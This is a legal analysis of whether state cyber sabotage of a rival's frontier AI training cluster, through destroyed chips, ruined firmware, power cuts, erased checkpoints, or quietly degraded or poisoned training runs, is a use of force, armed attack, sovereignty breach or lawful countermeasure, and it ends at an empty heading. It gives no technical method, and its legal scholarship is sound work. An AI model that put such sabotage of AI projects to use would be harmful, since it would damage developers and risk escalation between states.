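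The test depends on an operation's results, not the weapon used. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the UN Charter's rules cover any use of force, whatever the weapon. UN expert groups that included the United States, China and the other three permanent members of the Security Council have since agreed that the ban on force applies to cyber operations.

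Comparing a cyberattack's effects with those of a conventional weapon works well when the attack causes physical damage. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that a cyberattack is a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage a bomb or missile would do. The comparison is much less helpful when an operation disrupts a computer system without physically damaging it. The International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment suggests that force can be indirect, because the court treated arming and training guerrillas as force. But the court did not treat funding them as force, and the UN Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to include economic coercion in the ban on force.

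For these unclear cases, the experts listed eight factors that they expected governments to weigh:

- **Severity**: how much harm the operation did, how widely and for how long
- **Immediacy**: how soon the harm appeared
- **Directness**: how closely the harm followed from the operation, without other causes in between
- **Invasiveness**: how far the attacker intruded, and how secure the target was
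- **Measurability**: how easily anyone can identify and count the effects
- **Military character**: whether the operation had a link to military activity
- **State involvement**: how closely a state took part
- **Presumptive legality**: whether the act belongs to a category that international law generally permits, such as espionage, propaganda or economic pressure

Severity is the only factor that can decide a case alone. Physical harm to people or property is enough unless it is trivial, but inconvenience alone is never enough. Governments may also consider factors not on the list, such as the attacker's record, the political climate and whether the target was critical infrastructure.

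### How lawyers and governments classified Stuxnet

Schmitt told The Washington Times that the first group of experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, but disagreed on whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack. The commentary in *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) says that some members thought it was an armed attack because it damaged centrifuges. They left open whether Stuxnet's makers could have justified it as self-defense against an imminent attack.

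This disagreement is a little surprising because, according to the same commentary, the experts agreed that any use of force that damages or destroys property is grave enough to be an armed attack. But elsewhere they say that the harm must be "significant" and that the law does not settle how much is needed. Stuxnet broke perhaps 1,000 centrifuges and caused no reported injuries, so it seems to be one of these unsettled cases. The international lawyer Dan Joyner, in Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran*, also thought it was unlawful force but not an armed attack.

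Governments have said much less than lawyers about when a cyberattack is a use of force. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, studied whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data behind China's AI development. In a summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they note that many people argue Stuxnet was a use of force but that no state has claimed that it was. In a 2021 statement reproduced in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, Brazil said it was generally understood that no state had ever claimed that any cyberattack violated the ban on force.

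Iran had the most reason to call Stuxnet a use of force, but its officials had played the incident down, as Marco Roscini, another international lawyer, remarked in a comment on Joyner's article. Roscini also thought the public evidence against the United States and Israel fell well short of an acceptable standard of proof. To make the claim, Iran would have had to admit serious damage and accuse particular states without being able to prove their responsibility.

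In July 2020, the general staff of Iran's armed forces declared that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes, or would probably cause, widespread and grave material damage to property or people. The declaration emphasizes vital national infrastructure, public or private. It is debatable whether Stuxnet would meet this standard, because most of the known losses were in one part of one plant.

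### Five ways to disable the same cluster

Suppose that a company is training a frontier model on 100,000 chips in its own country, and that a rival state's intelligence service disables the project without hurting anyone. The service might do so in any of five ways:

- **(a)** The cooling fails, the chips' own protection against overheating fails too, and the heat destroys 10,000 of them.
- **(b)** The attack ruins the chips' firmware so badly that the company has to replace them.
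- **(c)** The cluster loses power for six hours.
- **(d)** The attack erases every checkpoint.
- **(e)** The attack quietly degrades the training run, and the finished model is poor.

The eight factors apply to (a) and (c) roughly as follows.

| Factor | (a) Heat destroys 10,000 chips | (c) Power fails for six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Strongly suggests force, because the attack destroys valuable property | Strongly suggests no force, because nothing breaks and the run loses about seven hours |
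| Immediacy | Suggests force, because the damage follows quickly | Suggests force, though the effects also end quickly |
| Directness | Suggests force, because the loss of cooling destroys the chips | Suggests force, because the loss of power stops the chips |
| Invasiveness | Suggests force if the cooling controls were well protected | Depends on how secure the power controls were |
| Measurability | Suggests force, because staff can count the dead chips | Suggests force, because staff can count the lost hours |
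| Military character | Weak, unless the cluster does military work | Weak, unless the cluster does military work |
| State involvement | Strong, because a state agency did it | Strong, because a state agency did it |
| Presumptive legality | Suggests force, because no generally permitted category covers destroying another state's property | Unclear, because governments have not treated this kind of disruption as force |

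Severity alone settles (a). If each chip cost $30,000, the company would have lost $300 million of equipment, and a bomb that did the same damage would clearly be a use of force. The operation's weak military character makes little difference, since the experts agreed that an operation that would be a use of force if soldiers carried it out is still one if spies do.

Counting the factors would be a mistake in (c), even though more of them point toward force than away from it. The experts thought that a highly invasive operation was unlikely to be force if it caused only inconvenience, such as a temporary denial of service, and losing seven hours of a three-month training run is not much worse.

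CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical case written for lawyers, supports this answer. In it, a state's intelligence service installs hidden equipment in a neighbor's electricity network and cuts power to tens of thousands of homes, many of them for days. The economy suffers, but there is no physical damage or injury. CCDCOE doubts that this would be a use of force. It thinks the lack of destruction counts strongly against calling it an armed attack, though it notes that some of the Tallinn experts would have counted severe but non-destructive harm to critical infrastructure as one.

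The six-hour power cut is milder because it affects only one company, is much shorter and doesn't cut power to homes. Even a government with a fairly broad view of armed attack might not count it as one. Singapore, for instance, gives the example of a "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure.

The answer could change if the saboteur blacked out the surrounding region to cut power to the cluster. CCDCOE points out that people might foreseeably die in a blackout, for example because hospitals lost power. The Tallinn experts agreed that all reasonably foreseeable consequences count when classifying an attack. A state that wanted to stay below the use-of-force threshold would therefore have both legal and humanitarian reasons to cut power only at the site.

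Whether (b), (d) and (e) are uses of force depends mainly on what counts as damage. The chips in (b) are physically intact but useless, while (d) and (e) harm only data. Lawyers also disagree about what kind of damage makes an operation an "attack" during a war. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) describes support for several answers, ranging from counting only physical damage to including the corruption of data. Those wartime rules serve a different purpose, so they do not determine whether a peacetime operation is a use of force.

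Under these factors, stealthy sabotage also seems less likely to count as a use of force. The degraded run in (e) might cost the company more than the dead chips in (a), but the harm would appear slowly and be hard to measure or trace to a cause, which would also help the attacker avoid blame.

### Whether the factors are law

One objection to the eight factors is that they only predict how governments will react and do not establish what the law is. Schmitt largely concedes this. The 2013 commentary says that "they are not formal legal criteria", and the Dutch government, which endorses the approach, also says they are not binding. The factors grew out of an article Schmitt published in 1999 and were meant to help a government planning or suffering a cyber operation guess whether other states would call it force.

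In international law, however, predicting how states will judge an act is closer to stating the law than predicting a ruling is in a domestic court. States create customary law through what they do and what they believe the law requires, and broad agreement among them can also settle what a treaty means. If nearly all governments came to judge cyber operations by these factors, the factors would fairly describe the law.

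Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that rejects the use of several factors, and a growing number that accept it. Denmark calls all eight useful, Norway names most of them, and NATO's cyber doctrine has a similar list. But Denmark also notes that few states have endorsed these particular factors. Governments tend to pick some and add others. The United States adds the attacker's intent, for example, and the African Union adds the duration of the attack.

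Most governments have not published a view. In *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, Khotcholava (2026) counts only 37 states that have, less than a fifth of the UN's members, though the African Union's common position covers many more. Schmitt devised the factors, edited both manuals and co-wrote the survey that reports their growing acceptance.

The factors have not predicted governments' reactions very well either. Stuxnet destroyed machinery, so on severity alone governments should have called it a use of force, but none did. James Lewis, a security scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticized the first edition when it came out as "writing way ahead of practice". Defenders of the factors can reply that silence does not mean approval. A government may keep quiet because it lacks proof, wants to hide its losses or wants to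 avoid pressure to retaliate.

This objection hardly affects (a), because governments widely agree, without relying on the factors, that a cyber operation causing extensive physical damage is a use of force. It matters much more for (c). Judging by the factors, most states would probably not call a six-hour power cut a use of force, but the victim might disagree, especially if it believed that the lost hours had made it lose an important lead. The US Defense Department's general counsel acknowledged this risk in 2020, saying that the target of an American operation might not share the department's view that the operation fell short of force.

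### When the victim may respond with force

Schmitt and Pakkam consider it well settled that a state suffering an armed attack by cyber means may respond with missiles or bombs, provided that the force is necessary and proportionate. Its allies may help. A government that chose cyber sabotage to avoid bombing a data center could therefore give its rival a legal basis for bombing in return.

It is uncertain whether destroying 10,000 frontier chips would be an armed attack. The experts' statement that any destruction of property is grave enough suggests that it would be, and the chips are worth far more than the 1,000 obsolete centrifuges in the Stuxnet case. But the experts could not agree on whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, and nobody has established that the price of the equipment is the right measure. The more the loss resembled the results of an air strike, the stronger the victim's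 case would be.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that the attacker's intention does not affect whether an operation is an armed attack. On that view, if the overheating unexpectedly started a fire that killed technicians, the operation could be an armed attack even though the attacker only meant to stop a training run. Most also thought that damage spreading to a third country could be an armed attack on that country, even if the original operation was too minor to be one.

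The cluster's location also matters. Destroying property on a state's territory can be an armed attack on that state. If an American company's cluster were in a Persian Gulf country, that country might have a claim, but it would be less clear that anyone had attacked the United States. The experts thought this would depend on factors such as the extent of the damage, whether the property was public or private, and whether the attacker chose it because of its nationality.

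A saboteur also may not be able to avoid the threshold by doing a little damage at a time. The experts agreed that related incidents can add up to an armed attack if the same attacker, or several attackers acting together, carried them out. France, Singapore and NATO take the same view. This matters for AI because a single brief interruption achieves little. A campaign long enough to delay a training run by a month would be much easier to describe as one grave attack than a six-hour power cut would be.

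However, the victim may lose the right to respond with force before it can use it. In CCDCOE's blackout scenario, investigators find the hidden equipment only after engineers have restored the power. CCDCOE concludes that force would no longer be necessary to repel an ongoing attack, although some scholars would allow force to prevent further attacks under certain conditions. A developer might likewise spend months finding out why its chips had failed and who was responsible. By then, its government could probably justify force only by showing that the campaign was continuing or that another attack was imminent.

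### The American view of the gap

Most states that have addressed the question accept the International Court of Justice's distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force. The United States, however, has maintained since the court's Nicaragua judgment that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defense, which leaves no gap between the two thresholds. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position "isolated" because no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations.

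| Classification of the sabotage | Victim's options on the prevailing view | Victim's options on the American view |
|---|---|---|
| Not a use of force | Responses without force, such as sanctions or countermeasures | Same |
| Use of force but not an armed attack | Responses without force | Force, if necessary and proportionate |
| Armed attack | Force, if necessary and proportionate | Same |

The disagreement matters only in the middle row, where some of the experts placed Stuxnet. If a foreign state destroyed chips in an American cluster and most lawyers put the damage in that row too, Washington could still claim a right to respond with force, but most other governments would consider that response itself illegal.

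The United States looks mainly for physical harm when deciding whether force has occurred, which makes its view less permissive than it may seem. In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel said that its lawyers consider whether an operation causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or mine had caused it. By that standard, the power cut in (c) would probably not be a use of force, so Washington would have no right under its own doctrine to respond with force.

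The doctrine also creates a problem for the United States if it commits the sabotage. If American hackers destroyed chips in a Chinese cluster, China could cite the American position to support its right to use force in self-defense, even if it didn't accept that position in general. Writing about Stuxnet, Joyner made the converse point that Americans who set a high bar for armed attack when Iran was the victim would have to accept the same bar for attacks on themselves.

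### Whether the saboteur could claim self-defense

If disabling a cluster is a use of force, the saboteur needs a legal justification. Without Security Council authorization, it would almost certainly have to argue that it was defending itself before the rival's AI could do harm. MIRI's draft agreement relies on this argument.

The Tallinn experts accepted self-defense against an imminent armed attack. Most of them thought a state may act, even if the attack is not moments away, once the attacker is clearly committed to it and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Australia has publicly adopted this standard. France accepts self-defense against an imminent and certain attack but rejects force against a merely possible one. The African Union's members seem doubtful about any right to act first.

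A state in an AI race could argue that it would lose its last chance to defend itself once its rival had a superintelligence. That might satisfy half of the standard, but the state would also have to show that its rival was clearly committed to an attack. Training a powerful model is no more proof of that than building a missile is. The fear that a rival will lose control of its AI fits the standard even less well, because a government that loses control by accident has not decided to attack anyone.

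Corn and Jensen reach a similar conclusion about China. They think its AI development is extremely unlikely to qualify as an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not justify sabotage as self-defense. They instead consider whether it could slow China's progress with carefully limited operations that do not amount to force. They wrote before the recent proposals to stop superintelligence. A government with strong evidence of a planned attack would have a better case, but in ordinary circumstances destroying a rival's chips would probably be illegal.

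The law also restricts threats. The Tallinn experts concluded that threatening a cyber operation is unlawful if carrying it out would be an unlawful use of force. Developing the ability to attack is not itself a threat, because a state has to communicate a threat, openly or by implication. States could therefore follow Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to prepare cyberattacks on AI projects without breaking this rule. A president would probably break it by announcing that the country would destroy any rival cluster training a superintelligence, but probably not by threatening to cut the same cluster's power for six hours.

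## Whether lost function, corrupted data or altered weights count as damage

Governments that would readily call destroying chips a use of force disagree about operations that leave the hardware physically intact, such as ruining the chips' firmware, erasing checkpoints or quietly degrading a training run. The case for calling these operations force is strongest for ruined firmware, because the company has to buy new chips, and weakest for a degraded run, although that could cost the company the most.

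### Four tests for damage

Lawyers and governments rely on roughly four tests, from narrow to broad:

- The physical test counts only death, injury and broken or destroyed objects.
- The replacement test also counts equipment that will not work again until somebody replaces physical parts.
- The function test counts any lasting loss of functionality, meaning that a system stops doing its job although nothing in it is broken.
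- The economic test asks how badly an operation hurt a country's economy or society, whether or not any machine stopped.

The physical, replacement and function tests come mostly from the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight once a war has begun. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians from "attacks" and defines an attack as an act of violence, so lawyers had to decide whether disabling a computer counts as violence. Some of the Tallinn experts kept to the physical test. Most preferred the replacement test but disagreed about whether having to reinstall an operating system met it. A few would have counted any loss of function that forced the victim to restore its data.

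The experts offered no such rule for peacetime force and left the hard cases to be assessed using their eight factors. Schmitt and Pakkam explain that, under this approach, other states might well treat an operation that crippled a national economy as a use of force, even though economic sanctions are generally lawful.

Scholars differ on when a cyber operation without physical harm could be an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam quote a version of the function test from Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, under which such an operation could qualify if it stopped a state from performing essential functions for a long time and the victim could not easily reverse the disruption. Yoram Dinstein doubted that purely financial losses could qualify, but thought the case for an armed attack would be clearer if the victim's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

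An August 2026 opinion article in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, defends something close to the physical test. It makes a serious argument that financial damage, "however costly", cannot justify a military response, because a looser reading would give powerful states more excuses to use force against weak ones. But the article also classes the 2015 blackout in Ukraine with the gravest attacks, although that operation did most of its harm by switching equipment off. This suggests that even supporters of a narrow test find it hard to apply to blackouts.

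### Government positions on force without physical damage

CCDCOE and Schmitt and Pakkam have collected the main official statements.

| Government or body | Year | Position on force without physical damage |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2019 | Possible, depending on such things as the operation's origin, the extent of the intrusion and the nature of the target |
| Netherlands | 2019 | "Cannot be ruled out" if the financial or economic impact is very serious |
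| United States | 2020 | Defense Department lawyers ask whether the operation caused physical injury or damage |
| Italy | 2021 | Counting lost function alone is "controversial", though modern reliance on computers could justify it |
| Norway | 2021 | Possible for digital sabotage of the banking system, or for widespread economic effects and destabilization |
| Denmark | 2023 | Possible if, for example, a malfunctioning financial system causes significant economic damage |
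| African Union | 2024 | Force if the scale and effects are comparable to those of conventional violence |

Apart from the American position, most of these statements leave a possibility open without saying when it would apply. The Dutch government went a little further than its own advisers, who wrote in 2011 that the UN Charter prohibits armed force with a real or potential physical impact, but not purely economic pressure. The African Union also said that an operation's effects depend on the extent of the damage, which leaves open what counts as damage.

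Governments have been more willing to count lost function at the higher threshold of armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam list ten, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Iran and Singapore, that count some losses of function. Every armed attack is also a use of force, so these governments must logically accept that lost function can be a use of force too. Yet Italy, one of the ten, still calls the matter controversial at the lower threshold of use of force, and may not have compared its two positions.

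The list also helps an AI developer less than its length suggests. Italy and Singapore were referring to critical infrastructure, and Ireland requires significant scale and impacts comparable to those of a conventional assault. A private company's training cluster provides no essential service while it is training a model that nobody uses yet. The argument would be stronger if the model were for the armed forces. France says that penetrating military systems to compromise its defenses could be a use of force, and it doesn't say that physical damage is necessary.

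Another argument is that a disruptive operation counts as force if the disruption is "significant enough to affect state security". This argument would help a victim of AI sabotage, because if superintelligence matters as much as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, losing a lead in developing it affects a state's security far more than a bank outage does. Advocates of sabotage therefore find it harder to describe disabling a rival's project as a minor disruption the more important they say the project is.

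CCDCOE objects that many kinds of political and economic pressure affect national security without counting as force. It adds that, as of 2022, little state practice supported a broader meaning.

### What the UN negotiators left out

From 2021 to 2025, a UN working group open to all member states discussed how international law applies to computer operations. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes two main camps. Australia, Japan, Israel, the Netherlands and others thought existing law was sufficient and wanted to work out how it applied. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and others wanted new binding rules. Brazil, the Philippines and a few others saw no contradiction between the two positions.

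The group worked by consensus, so any member could block a sentence. Its final report, in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), repeats the Charter's ban on force but does not specify when a cyber operation violates it. According to El Salvador's statement in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), negotiators removed a reference in an earlier draft to operations that could count as force because their scale and effects are comparable to those of traditional means.

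That sentence only restated the comparison that NATO, the African Union and many individual governments already accept, and it would have left open whether erased data counts as damage. If the group could not agree on even that sentence, an agreed rule on lost function or altered data is probably a long way off.

Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) describes other cuts between drafts. The chair removed a reference to a 2024 Red Cross conference resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. A proposed working group on international law also disappeared, partly because some European governments and the United States feared it would become a place to negotiate a treaty. Egypt called this omission "very alarming", and Australia, Brazil and Ireland regretted how little the report contains on international law.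 But Russia said the "automatic and unconditional" application of existing law was unacceptable.

The adopted text still describes international law as "applicable and essential", so Global Partners Digital overstates the change when it also says that the final version dropped the reaffirmation that international law applies at all.

The report lists data centers and cloud services among systems increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity, and IISD points out that it mentions the need to secure AI systems and their training data. The report also confirms that each state decides which infrastructure is critical, so a government could add its largest training clusters to its list before anyone attacked them. Other states would not have to agree that sabotaging the clusters was a use of force, but the victim's claim would look less like one thought up after the attack.

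A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working group in 2026. It will also decide by consensus, and international law is on its agenda. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, think governments are unlikely ever to reach a uniform understanding. They suggest that governments publish their own positions and apply them to fictional or real incidents. Few governments have done so for operations that cause no physical damage.

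### Whether data is an "object" in wartime

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects. If data counts as an object, erasing a hospital's records is such an attack, much like burning its paper files. Otherwise, the hospital has less protection, unless losing the records foreseeably harms people or equipment.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data was not an object, at least under the law at the time. They relied on the ordinary meaning of the word and on an official 1987 commentary that describes an object as something visible and tangible. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák argued the opposite in a 2015 article, which Biggio and Kastelic cite as a leading example of the broader view. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the question is unresolved, but that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would create an "important protection gap". Its examples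 include medical records, tax records, bank accounts and companies' client files.

Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* (2025) cites a December 2023 announcement by Ukraine's military intelligence service that it had hacked Russia's tax system and destroyed the entire database. The operation would have been unlawful if civilian data counts as an object. Otherwise, if nothing physical broke, the strict rules on attacks did not apply, though commanders would still have had a general duty to take care to spare civilians.

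| Question in the law of armed conflict | Yes | No | No clear position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an operation be an attack without physical damage? | 12 states | 6 states | 6 states |
| Is data an object? | 7 states | 2 states | 2 states |

These are Biggio and Kastelic's counts, and most governments appear in neither row. In more recent statements, states lean towards the broader view. Austria in 2024 and Colombia and Slovenia in 2025 interpreted "attack" broadly, and Austria and Colombia also treat data as an object. The Czech Republic, in 2024, compared an operation's effects with those of conventional weapons. Israel and Denmark are the two states that say data is not an object.

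Model weights are data, but they are not much like the records that the Red Cross wants to protect, because no patient or taxpayer depends on a half-trained model. Costa Rica's list of protected civilian data includes corporate data, which might cover weights. Even then, the weights could become a lawful military target if the armed forces were going to use the model.

The wartime rules could even favor cyber sabotage over bombing. Biggio and Kastelic consider malware that strikes the power grid serving two data centers, one with military applications and one with civilian ones. They conclude that if data counts as an object, an attacker who could gain a similar military advantage by erasing the military data or by destroying the building may have to erase the data, provided that doing so endangers civilians less.

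Whether the same erasure would be a use of force in peacetime is a separate question. The law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict exists, and it sets no minimum severity for an attack, so destroying a single truck is enough. Whether an operation is a use of force or an armed attack depends on its scale and effects. Defining a wartime attack broadly gives civilians more protection, but a broad definition of an armed attack also gives governments more grounds to use force.

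Governments give different answers to the two questions. In a 2019 document, France says that an operation in war can be an attack if a system stops providing its service, even temporarily. France also says there that a use of force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are "limited or reversible". Denmark does not consider data an object, but accepts that severe economic damage might count as a use of force. Costa Rica says civilian data is protected in war, but describes a peacetime use of force as causing harm like that from a conventional weapon.

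### Firmware, checkpoints and weights under each test

The table applies the four tests to the three operations, assuming that each does enough harm to matter.

| Test | (b) Ruined firmware | (d) Erased checkpoints | (e) Degraded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Probably not force, because the chips are intact | Not force | Not force |
| Replacement | Force, because the company has to replace the chips | Not force, because the storage still works | Not force, because every machine still works |
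| Function | Force | Doubtful, because the cluster can start a new run at once | Doubtful, because the model works, only worse |
| Economic | Probably not force, because the loss falls on one company | Probably not force, for the same reason | Probably not force, unless the harm spreads through the economy |

The physical test counts a burned-out chip as damaged but not a chip that can never start again because of its firmware, which is strange because both are useless and cost the company the same to replace. Most governments would probably see little difference, and even American lawyers might call the chips damaged. The case for damage would be much weaker if engineers could reload the firmware without replacing anything. That would be like reinstalling an operating system, and the majority of the Tallinn experts split over whether needing to do so counts as damage. NATO's cyber doctrine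 lists reversibility as a factor, and here it would weigh against calling the operation a use of force.

Whether erasing checkpoints counts as damage depends almost entirely on whether the company can restore the weights from a copy elsewhere, though the attacker's code could be identical in both cases. Australia's position is based on the consequences that an attacker intended or could reasonably expect, so a saboteur who also tracked down the backups could hardly claim that the loss was unexpected.

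Because weights have no physical form, the way they are lost matters more in law than it does to the company. If a bomb destroyed the storage room holding the only checkpoint, the wrecked building and equipment would make the attack a use of force, even if they were worth far less than the weights. If malware erased the same files, the storage devices could be reused immediately, so there would be no damage under the physical and replacement tests. Schmitt recalls in *The Law of Cyber Warfare* that the Tallinn experts could not agree on whether remotely erasing or altering data violates a state's sovereignty, which is a much lower bar than force.

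The degraded run separates cost from legal gravity most sharply. Suppose that the 90-day run uses all 100,000 chips and that each costs $2 an hour to operate. The whole run then costs $432 million. On these assumptions, and with chips at $30,000 each, the losses would be:

| Operation | Loss |
|---|---|
| (b) The attack ruins the firmware of 10,000 chips | $300 million for new chips |
| (d) The attack erases every checkpoint on day 45, and no copy survives | $216 million of computing |
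| (e) The company discovers on day 90 that the model is worthless | $432 million of computing |

These figures are illustrative and ignore the value of lost time. Ruining all 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, far more than either of the other operations. The $432 million is the most that one degraded run could waste in computing, since a slightly damaged model would still be worth something. But the saboteur might spoil the next run too, which would bring the company's loss to up to $864 million with no damage to hardware.

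Even so, the degraded run would probably fail the economic test. The governments that accept this test were thinking of banking systems and whole economies, and $432 million is less than ten minutes of American economic output. The victim could claim it had lost a technological lead worth vastly more, but it would have to prove what the model could have done without the sabotage, and there is no undamaged version for comparison.

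The function test does not clearly count altered weights as damage either. Ireland's statement is among the broadest, since it covers the "impairment" of a system's functionality as well as its incapacitation, and a model that reasons badly is arguably impaired. But the computers still work as they did before, and the model still answers questions. Fast16 similarly broke nothing when it ran, but it could spoil later work that relied on its false results. Corn and Jensen also discuss poisoning training data as something a state might do without using force.

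The classification could change if the company released the model without noticing the sabotage. A sabotaged model that helped to run a power plant or a hospital might cause physical harm, and all reasonably foreseeable consequences count. Even Israel, which takes a narrow view of wartime attacks, would count a loss of function that was expected to lead to physical damage. A saboteur who only wanted the model to perform too poorly for anyone to use could argue that such harm was unlikely, but that argument would be weaker if the company had already announced where it planned to use the model.

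No government appears to have said how it would classify altered weights. Until some do, a saboteur's lawyers would probably advise corrupting the model rather than breaking the chips. If its leading company lost a year's work, the victim's government might still decide that the operation was an attack, and nothing agreed at the UN so far would prove it wrong.

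## What the law allows when sabotage is not force

An operation that stays below the threshold of force can still be unlawful. Hackers who quietly corrupt a rival's model may violate its sovereignty or break the rule against intervening in its affairs. If the rival has broken an AI agreement, the saboteur can defend an otherwise unlawful operation as a countermeasure. But an announced, reversible shutdown meets the conditions for countermeasures more easily than the secret damage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

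### Sovereignty and non-intervention

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Governments disagree about whether a foreign cyber operation can break international law simply by infringing sovereignty. Britain thinks it cannot. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018), Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said he was "not persuaded", as quoted by Just Security, that sovereignty produces a specific rule for cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. A later attorney general, Suella Braverman, repeated the point in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022). She argued that a prohibition must be clearly established in law, and that states should protect the legitimate traffic that crosses borders millions of times a second.

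According to Lawfare, most states have rejected the British position and consider a violation of sovereignty unlawful in itself. They still have to decide which operations violate sovereignty. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether erasing or altering data does, so degrading a training run is a doubtful case even for governments that accept the rule. Ruining firmware is a clearer violation because the company has to replace equipment.

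The disagreement affects how a victim may respond. The victim may take countermeasures if the sabotage was unlawful, but is otherwise limited to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. The British view therefore gives saboteurs more freedom and their victims fewer ways to respond. Britain has its own force for offensive cyber operations, so it may consider this trade-off worthwhile.

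Nobody seriously disputes that the rule against intervention exists. Under the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, a state breaks it by coercing another state on a matter that state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. A country's AI policy presumably qualifies, so the main difficulty is deciding what counts as coercion. In the narrow sense, coercion means forcing a government to act or preventing it from acting, as when hackers delay an election. Braverman favored a broader sense, which can include depriving a state of control over such a matter, though she admitted the boundaries are unsettled.

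Secretly degrading a company's training run is hardly coercive in the narrow sense, because the government does not know anyone is trying to influence it. It might be coercive in the broad sense, especially if the government owned the project. Braverman's examples come from energy, medical care, economic stability and elections, not AI. They include cutting power to homes, hospitals and banks, so blacking out a region to stop a cluster would probably be a prohibited intervention even if it was not a use of force.

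A saboteur who makes demands is in a weaker legal position than one who only wants the project to fail. The threats that Hendrycks and colleagues would use to obtain inspections look like coercion in either sense.

### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging China's data

Corn and Jensen, both law professors, considered sabotage as a way for the United States to offset the advantage China gets from collecting data on a huge scale, though they say they are not advocating it. They judge that poisoning data is unlikely to be a use of force. In their summary for the Lieber Institute, they argue that it would be coercive or not depending on the result the saboteur intends, not on the act of corruption or on whether the data is public or private. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation could be a prohibited intervention. The source of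 the data and its value to AI development would matter too. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and they compare it with espionage in this respect. A carefully limited operation might therefore be lawful even if China had done nothing wrong.

The most serious objection to Corn and Jensen's argument concerns sovereignty, which their full chapter discusses but their summary does not. If sovereignty is a binding rule, as most states believe, breaking into Chinese computers and altering data could violate it even though no rule mentions sabotage. Corn and Jensen could reply that governments have not agreed that altering data is enough to violate sovereignty. A saboteur might also avoid entering any computer in China by placing false data on public websites for Chinese developers to collect.

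Their test of intention also seems to weaken their case. China has announced a strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the operations they discuss are meant to impede its progress. An operation designed to defeat a government's declared policy does not leave that government free to pursue the policy, so the operation would probably be coercive in Braverman's broad sense. Their case would be stronger for an operation against a single company's project.

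The historical examples do little to show that sabotage short of force is lawful. In 1916 German saboteurs blew up war supplies in New York harbor, which was plainly violent. In the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software. States do commit sabotage in peacetime, but customary law also depends on what they believe they are entitled to do, and a government that hides an operation is not claiming a right to carry it out.

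Corn and Jensen are probably right about minor tampering. But an operation slight enough to be safely lawful would rarely stop a frontier project.

### Countermeasures against a party that breaks an AI agreement

A state has a better legal case for sabotage if its rival has broken a treaty. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility. Courts generally treat these articles as a good statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty.

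| Condition | What the articles require |
|---|---|
| Prior breach | The target state is responsible for an unlawful act that injured the state responding to it |
| Purpose | The measure is meant to make the target stop and repair the harm, not to punish it |
| Notice | The injured state demands compliance, announces its decision and offers to negotiate |
| Proportionality | The measure is commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the breach and the rights involved |
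| Reversibility | The measure allows normal obligations to resume, as far as possible |
| Limits | The measure does not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach diplomatic inviolability |
| Termination | The measure ends once the target has complied |

In a hypothetical case, countries A and B have joined an agreement that bans large training runs but does not mention sabotage. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, A would have accepted Protective Actions in advance, and B could rely on those. A's government secretly starts a 90-day run on 100,000 chips at a private company's site. B discovers the run and disables the site's network for two weeks without damaging anything.

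B needs to be right about the breach. The International Law Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk, so an honest mistake would leave B responsible for its own unlawful act. The amount of computation would seldom be in doubt. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10^24 operations, which they calculate would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips two years. At that rate, 100,000 chips would pass it in about three hours. B would find it harder to prove that the chips were training a new model, since the draft still allows companies to run old ones.

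A's government ordered the run, so A is responsible for the breach even though the site is private. If the company had acted alone, A would probably be in breach only if it had failed in a duty to prevent such runs. The company loses money in either case, but the Commission accepts that countermeasures may incidentally harm businesses or even bankrupt them. A's breach would not excuse B for violating the rights of a third country, such as one whose government kept its own systems at the site.

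Proportionality should not be a serious obstacle. Two idle weeks cost about $67 million, at $2 an hour for each chip, and delay the run by roughly 16 percent. B's injury is difficult to price, because the run has threatened its security but not yet caused it any loss. But courts and arbitrators have looked beyond money. In a 1978 dispute, France refused to let an American airline switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted the suspension, although it hurt the French side rather more, because a question of principle was also at stake. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when it ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.

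### Notice and reversibility

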